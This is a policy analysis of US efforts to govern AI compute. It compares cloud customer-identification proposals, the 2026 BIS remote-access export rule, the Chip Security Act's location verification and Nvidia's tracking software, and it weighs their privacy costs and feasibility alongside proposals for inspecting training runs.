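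Only foreign customers would have needed full verification. But a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, and it can't rely on the answers alone, since a foreign hacker would claim to be American. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 300,000 are foreign and 50 are foreign hackers. It would have to ask all 1,000,000 their nationality and verify 300,000 identities to get the 50 hackers' names on file, and some of those names would be false.

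The duty to report AI training was much narrower. A provider that learned of a foreign customer's covered training run would have had 15 days to tell Commerce. It would have had to report the customer's identifying details, the estimated number of operations, the run's expected dates, and how the customer trained the model and protected its weights. Most of this is usage data, though details of training methods can be valuable trade secrets. The provider would not have had to hand over the training data or the model.

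### What the critics wrote

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, objected to the reporting of subscriber data to the government. The objection has some force under American law, apart from any constitutional limit on such demands. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer storage or processing to the public to give customer records to the government, unless an exception such as a subpoena or the customer's consent applies. Investigators can subpoena records such as names, addresses, payment details and network addresses. Under the proposed rule, the government would have received the same kinds of information about some AI developers without asking for it case by case.

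One reply is that the proposal left most of the information with the cloud companies. Commerce would have received the names of customers doing large training runs, while ordinary customers' records would have stayed with their provider unless an investigator used legal process. With the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the reports would have named very few organisations. This is a good answer to the worry about mass reporting, but it doesn't justify denying those few the protection of a subpoena. A provider could instead have reported that a run had crossed the threshold and named the customer only when an official obtained an order. Commerce would have learned about the run slightly more slowly, and the law on subscriber records would have continued to apply.

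The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which represents web hosts and similar companies, complained about the proposal's breadth and its effect on small providers. A firm that rents out a few hundred cheap servers has no compliance department. Commerce had proposed letting providers adapt their procedures to their size and risks. Providers could also apply for an exemption from the identification rules if they ran an approved programme to detect and stop abuse of their services. But the smallest firms might have found the exemption hardest to get, since they would have had to build such a programme first. The exemption would also have replaced one kind of monitoring with another, because detecting abuse means watching how customers behave.

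Egan and Heim's threshold meets the coalition's objection much better. If the rule applied only to customers renting thousands of AI chips, most web hosts would have no one to identify. But this works only for AI. A hacker may need just one cheap server, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would miss most of the people Trump's order was meant to catch. Commerce had used one rule for two dangers that needed opposite designs. Broad checks made sense for hackers, but checks for AI training could have been limited to a small number of organisations.

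The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, questioned the rule's cost and effectiveness. The threshold also helps with cost, because an identity check assumed to cost $3 would take most of a month's revenue from a $5-a-month server but would be trivial next to a $110 million training run.

The complaint about effectiveness is harder to answer for hackers than for large AI customers. Hackers who already pay with stolen cards can sign up under stolen names, or rent from a foreign company instead. Innocent customers are the most likely to give accurate details. A defender of the rule could reply that it would still make attacks slower and more expensive, and that false details can help an investigator connect several accounts. That seems true, but the benefit is modest compared with the burden of millions of checks. Large AI customers would find it much harder to hide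 behind a stolen identity, because they have to pay enormous bills for months. They could still go abroad, which is why Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt similar schemes.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order that day, including its instruction to collect reports on training runs, but his own 2021 order remained. The government did restrict rented computing in November 2026, but it relied on export law and was mainly concerned with China.

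### The remote access rule of November 2026

American export controls had let Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rent them in other countries. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, the government had taken the position since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Software that tracks where chips are, such as Nvidia's, wouldn't close this gap, because a chip can stay where it should be while someone in another country uses it.

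On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, released a rule that took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The fullest account is *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to certain companies.

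"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, which would cost up to $30 million. It takes fewer of the newer, faster chips to reach it.

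TPP measures speed, while the thresholds in the AI laws of 2023 and 2024 are based on the total operations in a training run. At half speed, 760 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than eight years to perform 10²⁶. So the new rule applies to far smaller installations than anyone would use to train a leading model, and it can apply to inference as well as training.

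The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of these countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered, but an independent Singaporean company with Chinese employees is not. BIS has applied this test to companies buying chips since November 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), and the new rule extends it to companies that rent them.

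A company's headquarters can be hard to establish. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a chip buyer, of helping to divert Nvidia chips. In reports published on the same day, Johnson calls the company Chinese, while Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, calls it Singaporean.

#### What data centres have to find out

The rule, as Johnson quotes it, requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. A data centre has to learn who ultimately owns its large customers and how much compute they use. Export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a company can't defend itself by saying it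 didn't ask. The general export regulations also require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years.

The number of customers a data centre must check depends on whether the limit of 12,000,000 units applies to each customer or to all of them together. Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity" with a listed headquarters, which suggests a separate limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies" and to total access at a data centre, which suggests adding the customers together. The difference matters for privacy because a data centre can ignore all its small customers if the limits are separate, but one with many customers may need to know where even the small companies are based if the limit applies to the total.

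Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work and copy data as a single system, towards one total. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping compute for customers from the listed countries separate from everyone else's. This would make the total easier to calculate, and would also sort customers by the nationality of their owners.

Customers may also have to explain what they use the chips for. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. A data centre relying on this exemption needs some evidence that the customer is running a recommendation system and not training a chatbot. A signed statement reveals little about the customer's work and is easy to falsify. Inspecting the software would provide better evidence but would expose the customer's content. Usage data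 may sometimes help, but training a recommendation model could look much like training a language model.

Since the licence is for supplying chips, the chip seller may also need information about a data centre's customers. It can't judge whether it needs a licence without knowing something about them. The data centre could hand over its customer list, or promise in the contract that its customers from the listed countries will stay below the threshold. A promise would keep the customers' names private, but the seller would still have to investigate if it had reason to doubt the promise.

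The government already requires some customers' names from companies applying for certain chip export licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from January, covers applications to export some less powerful AI chips to China. The company receiving the chips must use strict know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or whose parent company is based in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

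The November rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers smuggling more likely there. According to Stan, companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed on the shipments.

#### The early reaction

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "contestable" claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal. Data centres' old customer records could therefore become evidence against them, even though the government had treated cloud computing as outside export law in its published opinions.

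The first responses to the rule were mostly about trade and compliance. Morrison Foerster encouraged companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines data centres. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Privacy groups have had less opportunity to object than they did in 2024, because BIS put the rule into force before asking for comments. They can comment until January 19, 2027.

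### How the two rules compare

The 2024 proposal would have required more information about each person, including contact details, payment information and a continuing record of connections. The 2026 rule mainly covers who owns a company and how much compute it uses. Neither requires cloud companies to hand over customers' content. The new rule's exemption for recommendation systems is the part most likely to lead to someone inspecting that content.

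The new rule also affects far fewer people. The 2024 proposal covered a foreign student with a free trial, whereas a data centre with only a few dozen AI chips can't reach the 2026 threshold. Even if BIS adds customers together, the questions go to companies using advanced chips, not to people who rent ordinary web servers.

The new rule does less well on who gets the information. Under the 2024 proposal, the cloud company would have kept nearly all of it, and Commerce would have received reports on a few large training runs. Now a data centre may have to satisfy its chip supplier, and BIS can examine the customers when someone applies for a licence. The rule also applies to data centres around the world that use American chips. A Malaysian data centre might have to investigate an Indonesian customer's owners to satisfy officials in Washington, even if neither company's government had agreed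 to it.

Neither scheme has strong protection against later expansion. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps licence applications from the public, which helps a company worried about its competitors, but it doesn't stop the government from lowering the threshold or adding countries to the list. BIS used the same Act to issue the November rule without advance notice, and could try to do so again. However, a system that has collected information only on large companies would be of limited use for watching individuals. Extending it to individuals would require data centres to start gathering records they don't currently need, and people would have a chance to notice.

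### Three customers

Suppose three Chinese customers rent H100s from an American cloud company's data centre in Ireland. A hobbyist uses one chip for a weekend, a start-up uses 256 for 60 days, and a large laboratory uses 20,000 for 150 days. At half speed, their chips perform about 9 × 10¹⁹, 7 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations respectively. For comparison, in the table both the 2023 and 2024 schemes are assumed to use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI training.

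| Customer | Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Commerce's proposal, 2024 | Remote access rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | No check | Full identification and a log of IP addresses | No licence |
| Start-up | No check | The same, plus the names of its main owners | No licence on its own account, but its 4 million TPP may count towards the data centre's total |
| Large laboratory | Identification and records, with a report if it is high-risk | The same as the start-up, plus a report to Commerce on the training run | Licence needed, at about 316 million TPP |

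The start-up's position under the 2026 rule depends on the data centre's other customers. If the limit applies to the data centre's total, three such start-ups, using 768 chips between them, would bring that total to just over 12 million TPP. The data centre would then need a licence even though each company was well below the threshold, and it could learn that it needed one only by finding out where all three had their headquarters.

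If the customers were French, the 2023 and 2024 columns would stay the same. None of the customers would need a licence under the 2026 rule, although the data centre would still have to make sure the laboratory had no Chinese parent company.

If the laboratory were American, the 2024 proposal would require only enough checking to confirm that, and the training run would go unreported. The 2026 rule would not require a licence either. Only Egan and Heim's scheme would identify the laboratory, because it depends on the size of the purchase and not the buyer's nationality. Most of the companies training the most powerful models are American, so the two government schemes would reveal little about the developers who matter most to someone worried about the dangers of AI itself.

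## Tracking the location of AI chips

The remote access rule mainly restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but smugglers also bring chips into China itself. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of a bill to track chips, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024.

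Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). BIS has too few staff to follow chips through a chain of resellers in several countries. Supporters of location verification want regular proof, from each chip or the company holding it, that the chip is still where it should be.

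### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) is a database copy of the House bill's first version, which would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering. Commerce would also have had to study ways to check a chip's workload and to change how an illegally acquired chip functioned, and then require any methods it found appropriate.

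Two months later, a revised draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dropped both of those studies. It also extended the deadline to one year and added that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely.

Bill Huizenga, the Act's main sponsor in the House, offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) applies the duty only to export-controlled chips and computers for data centres once they are outside the United States. It doesn't cover gaming chips or ordinary computer processors. Commerce could choose among several kinds of verification and vary the requirements by region and company.

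| Method | What the checker finds out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic inspection of the site | Which chips are there, and whatever else the inspector sees | The owner can prepare for a predictable visit |
| Signed statement from a trusted operator | That the operator claims to have all its chips | It depends on the operator's honesty |
| Timed signal from a server | Which chip replied, and the greatest distance it could be from the server | The chip needs a network connection and a key that nobody has copied |

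The Act calls the signed statement an "attestation", but unlike the attestation described earlier, it is signed by a company rather than the chip. The operator must normally be an American company or a subsidiary of one and keep the chips under secure control. Commerce could also accept other methods that give strong evidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out the first weakness in the table, which is that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled inspection. Surprise visits would solve that problem but would be more intrusive.

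#### Who gets the data

The Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only after finding credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Act could be run that way, but Huizenga's text also allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip. Commerce may require anyone involved in designing, selling, shipping or guarding exported chips to supply the information for that record. The 2025 bill already contained a similar power over licence holders. Supporters who rely on the data staying with companies therefore have to explain why Commerce would not use a power the Act gives it.

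The conditions for reporting a chip have also changed. The original bill required a report when a company had credible information that something was wrong. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, requires a report if, after a reasonable time for repairs, the mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Huizenga's June text lets Commerce decide whether to impose this requirement.

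A chip's failure to report its location is weak evidence that it was smuggled. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside internet connection. If, hypothetically, 1% of 1,000,000 exported chips failed to report for innocent reasons, the companies would have to account for 10,000 chips, and BIS would probably have to send inspectors to some of the sites. Repairs and signed statements might settle most cases, though a smuggler could give the same explanations.

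#### Its status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (2025), wtfvote.us' record of the bill's progress. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

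In July, senators prepared to add the Act and two other bills on chip exports to their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news report reprinted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the additions on December 3. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. However, it had not become law by December 5, and the final text could still change the rules on reporting and records.

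### Measuring distance by delay

A chip's internet address and GPS are both unreliable guides to its location. Traffic can pass through a computer in another country, which hides where it started. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. A delay-based check instead uses the fact that nothing travels faster than light.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip identifies itself by signing the number with its attestation key, and the server times the round trip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply and reuse it later.

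Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel from the server to the chip and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km between them. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Showing that it is within 80 km, roughly the 50-mile precision that the Action Fund gives for this method, requires a reply in less than about 0.8 milliseconds.

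The result is a maximum distance, because busy networks, indirect cables and the chip's own calculations all add time. A chip in the next building might take 5 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it is within 500 km. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but an 80 km limit still leaves little room for delay. If the chip needs 0.5 milliseconds to sign the number, only 0.3 milliseconds remain for travel, so the chip has to be within 30 km to pass.

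Checks for smuggling to China often need much less precision. Singapore is more than 1,900 km from the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in either place. Moving a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would add at least 25 milliseconds to its response time over fibre. A data centre in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border, would need a stricter test.

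A smuggler could send signals slightly faster by radio, which travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would therefore treat a 10-millisecond reply as showing only that the chip was within 1,500 km. For a checker in Singapore, that still rules out mainland China.

#### Ways to cheat

CSIS reports that critics worry smugglers could fool location checks with virtual private networks (which make traffic appear to come from elsewhere), relay computers or artificial delays. These methods are a serious problem for systems that rely on an internet address or treat a long delay as proof of a great distance. They are much less of a problem for a test that requires a fast reply, because adding delay makes a chip look farther away and a relay computer near the server still has to wait for the distant chip's signature.

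To pass the location check, a smuggler would need to extract the chip's secret key and put a device containing it near the landmark server, or else corrupt the server. Both are possible, especially with a government's help, but they are harder than redirecting traffic, and the smuggler would have to extract a separate key from every chip. A smuggler who disconnects the chip fails the check and gives investigators another unresponsive chip to look into.

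An accurate location check also doesn't show who is using the chip, a gap that the remote access rule addresses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that opposes the Act, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model.

#### What the check reveals

The server's operator learns that a particular chip was connected at a particular time and was within a certain distance of the server. The test requires no information about the model, the data or the calculations on the chip. In the terms used earlier, it collects a little usage data and no content.

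Even those data can be sensitive when combined with a customer list. Frequent checks could reveal how many chips a company has in a region, when it expands and when it takes machines offline, which would interest competitors. Checking less often, or recording only whether each chip passed, would reveal less. An official checking whether a chip is in China doesn't need its exact address in Singapore.

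The cost appears low. CSIS cites estimates of less than $1 million for the necessary update to the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers' annual cost would equal the price of about 60 to 310 H100s at $40,000 per chip. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s using Google's existing cloud servers, according to Transformer, so some of the new servers may be unnecessary. The estimates leave out the cost of investigating failed checks, which could be larger.

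### Could tracking make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that a system for finding smuggled chips could also put legitimate owners' chips at risk. American companies sell the same chips to governments, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure. A hacker who found a flaw in the tracking system might learn where those chips were or gain further access to the machines that use them. If the system could also change how a chip worked, an attacker might disable the chip, and people could die if a hospital or safety system depended on it. Older chips might keep the flaw long after engineers had fixed it in new ones.

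Exempting chips in the United States wouldn't fully answer this argument, because a manufacturer might install the same software everywhere. The Center also points to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. A researcher found a major design flaw in it.

The Action Fund replies that Clipper let officials read private communications, while a delay-based check only gives a chip's rough location. The owner would control the software, which could use the same secure connections that Nvidia's chips already use to prove their identity and configuration. So the check would need no new hardware and no way to read the customer's work.

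The substance of this reply is good. It doesn't show that the added software would be free of flaws, and even a small program can give an attacker access. But a program that can only sign a number is much less dangerous than one that can change the chip's settings. The Center was responding to the original bill, which included a study of ways to change a chip's functions, so it had good reason to worry about remote disabling. The later drafts removed that study, which had provided much of the support for the Center's most alarming scenario.

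The Action Fund goes too far, however, when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors (hidden ways into a system), kill switches and spyware. Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the Act may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully undermine its security. The Act therefore doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one either. Another clause preserves the government's other powers to enforce export law, and Commerce would have to keep assessing "any other method" it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A real ban would bar Commerce from requiring remote disabling under this Act or any other export law.

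### Feasibility and foreign buyers

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked the House committee for a full technical review before it legislated. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its concern about testing was reasonable, because a demonstration on a few chips doesn't show how the method would work on hundreds of thousands of them, across unreliable networks and with owners who may try to defeat it.

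Some of the practical objections are weaker against the Act's current text. CSIS notes that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, but the Act doesn't require physical changes for location verification. Data centres without an internet connection could use inspections or signed statements. The Action Fund also argues against demanding worldwide proof that the system works before passing a law, because without one nobody would deploy the system widely enough to produce that proof. A trial with a limited group of foreign customers would be a sensible way to gather evidence and would directly test the association's claim.

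In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be located or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained backdoors, and in August it published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

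American lawmakers had been publicly discussing both features, so a Chinese customer had some reason to ask about them. But a proposal to add a feature is not evidence that existing chips have it. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes the bill as including provisions for a remote kill switch, although the original version only told Commerce to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips and to adopt any it found suitable.

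Nvidia's commercial worry was that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over concerns that its software gives America control. Governments might turn to chips from Europe, Israel or China even if these were slower. Even a technically harmless check could reduce sales if buyers expected Washington to add to it later, because engineers can't disprove that expectation by showing them the current version.

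Supporters answer that buyers should compare tracking with what they would face without it. If officials can't tell where chips go, they may restrict sales to whole countries, which also pushes customers towards other suppliers. Such restrictions are plausible, since BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026. But the Act doesn't guarantee customers easier access in exchange for tracking. Commerce only has to report any recommendations for relaxing the controls, so a buyer could face both tracking and a licence requirement.

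There is little direct evidence about what buyers would do. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a Malaysian business, said it would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if this helped its customers get approval for chips. That suggests some buyers care more about getting the chips than about being tracked. But this is only one company, and Nvidia's rivals may be more attractive in a few years.

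### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, while its trade association was still opposing mandatory tracking. The software lets a data-centre company see its chips across several sites, monitor their condition and use cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts this episode and a later one that was more awkward for the industry.

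In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could do what the Act required. He summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". His account would be weak evidence by itself, because he supports the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But it fits both the H100 demonstration and what Nvidia did next.

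On November 30, while Congress was investigating its sales to Megaspeed, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, and Nvidia would continue to check some sites in person. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

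After this, it is hard to argue that Nvidia can't build location verification or run it for many cooperative customers, so the industry's broadest claim of infeasibility no longer holds. The figure of 100,000 chips is weaker evidence that the software would catch smugglers. It counts chips covered before the new requirement, and companies that install a monitoring tool by choice are probably not the ones hiding chips. It is also smaller than the estimated number of chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone.

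Nvidia's announcement doesn't explain how the software establishes location. If it relies on the internet address a machine reports, a smuggler could fool it fairly easily. A signed and timed reply would be much stronger evidence. A shell company that plans to vanish after one purchase may never install the software, and Nvidia's threat to refuse further sales would do little to deter it. To stop such a company, someone would have to notice quickly that its chips had never sent a location, or make it install the software before the chips arrived.

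The requirement also weakens a distinction that Nvidia had used to defend itself. The Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software features "controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors. A neocloud may still operate Fleet Intelligence itself, but it can no longer refuse to use it and remain in good standing with Nvidia. The customer's consent is therefore a weaker safeguard, although the software is still not a backdoor, since the customer knows it is there.

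#### What BIS could see

Fleet Intelligence can collect more data than a delay-based check needs. Data-centre companies use such tools to monitor each chip's temperature and power use, and the Action Fund acknowledges that patterns in power use could reveal when a company is training AI models. It argues that customers who accept this monitoring for business reasons should accept a location check too. But those customers agreed to share the data with a supplier, not a foreign government.

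For an audit, BIS should need only the chip's identity, whether it passed the location check and when the check took place. Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will receive just those facts, a fuller record or continuing access to the system. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can read the code to see what data it collects, but they can't learn from it what officials may later demand from Nvidia.

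The Act could settle this by limiting what Commerce may collect and how long it may keep it. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and security risks when it develops enhanced mechanisms, and to consider foreign privacy laws when it writes the first regulations. The text does not limit how long the government may keep its record of chip locations and users, or prohibit using the record for other purposes.

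Some supporters already have a purpose in mind beyond stopping smuggling. Rehman wants Commerce's record of chips to be compulsory, partly because it could later help governments verify a treaty on AI. That may be a good use, but it would be scope expansion as defined earlier, because an anti-smuggling record would become part of a system for limiting AI development. Foreign companies that accepted tracking to stop smuggling might reasonably want a say in whether it is used this way.

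#### From tracking to disabling

A location check doesn't require the power to switch off customers' chips, and Nvidia announced no such power on November 30. A chip that fails the check can keep working while someone investigates. Separating detection from punishment protects innocent owners, because a broken cable or a faulty landmark server would lead to an inquiry rather than the shutdown of a data centre.

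Foster wants to go further, and told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. If licences could expire or be withdrawn, this would work much like a kill switch for any task that needs a connection. The officials issuing licences could stop an owner from using a chip without having to see what it was computing. A mistaken refusal could therefore do far more harm than a mistaken report about the chip's location.

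## Checking what AI data centres compute

A chip can pass every location check and still be training a forbidden model. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a forbidden training run may differ from a lawful one only in its code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Most researchers working on this problem therefore want a program rather than a person to examine the code and data.

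### Shavit's design

While a model is training, its weights are spread across the memory of many chips, because no single chip can hold them all. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip would copy that chip's share of the weights at random moments and save the copy in storage that the owner controls. The chip would keep only a hash of the copy, in memory that the owner can't alter. The training data, the settings and the random starting point determine the weights almost completely, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the training run.

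The owner would also keep a "training transcript" containing the data in the order used, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors would at first receive only hashes of it. They would then pick some chips at random, confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. To keep inspectors out of the building, the owner could send the chips to a neutral site with their storage removed, a compromise similar to the "managed access" used in chemical plant inspections.

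Every fingerprint on a sampled chip has to match a transcript. To check this, the owner would load the real transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. A program there would confirm that the transcript matches the hashes handed over earlier. It would re-run a few short stretches of the training to see whether each saved copy of the weights leads to the next. Then it would check whether the training followed the rule, for example by adding up the operations or measuring the finished model's dangerous abilities. The inspectors would see the verdict, and the data and weights would stay with the owner.

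#### How many chips to check

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part, the chance that a randomly chosen chip did not is 1 − *f*, and the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen chips did is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. So inspectors who check *n* chips at random will find at least one that did with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a company owns 1,000,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, so *f* is 0.01. Checking 100 chips gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of those 10,000. Checking 230 gives a 90% chance, and checking 459, fewer than one chip in 2,000, gives a 99% chance. If the company owned 10,000,000 chips and secretly used the same 10,000, *f* would fall to 0.001 and the inspectors would need about 2,300 checks for a 90% chance.

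Shavit's own formula allows for chips that took part in a run but had not yet saved a fingerprint. If chips save one every ten days on average, the chance that a chip saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, which reduces *f* slightly. He used the speed of an H100 to calculate how many checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Operations in the training run | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10,000,000 chips |
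|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Catching runs 400 times smaller takes about 400 times as many checks. A government that cares only about the largest runs can therefore leave nearly all chips uninspected, while one that wants to catch small runs has to inspect a large share of chips every year. The figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a fingerprint from the first half of such a run would look the same as one from a lawful run that stopped there.

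Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed to find runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. He assumed that there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. He arrived at 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had for nuclear sites in 2021. To find runs of about 10²⁶ operations, about 23 would be enough. The world may soon have many more chips than Shavit assumed, and the number of inspectors would grow in proportion. But even several thousand inspectors visiting data centres would be very different from the mass surveillance that critics describe.

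The duty to keep records would apply more widely than the inspections. One chip's share of the weights doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the owner of a sampled chip would need a transcript for small, lawful runs too. Shavit limits this burden by exempting personal computers, and calls policing them through their hardware "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He would also like to exempt some data-centre chips used for teaching and small research projects, but had no finished method for confirming that nobody had combined them for a large run.

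#### What Shavit left open

The hardest unsolved problem was proving that a transcript is genuine. Researchers had studied the similar problem of how a developer can prove that it trained a model, but their solutions were rules of thumb that other researchers had defeated. Shavit needed something stronger, because the owner knows the true history of the run and may use a great deal of computing power to fake another. Without a reliable way to test transcripts, inspectors would have a reason to demand the actual data and code.

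He also had no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing that runs on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Until somebody found one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the scheme, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. The design also depends on a directory of who owns which chips, and on security features that many chips already sold don't have. Location verification could help keep the directory accurate.

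### Hardware that can block a computation

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose having the hardware do much of the inspector's job. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the processor's secret keys, so the owner could no longer use it to prove anything. The designs would be open source so that rival governments could examine them for hidden functions.

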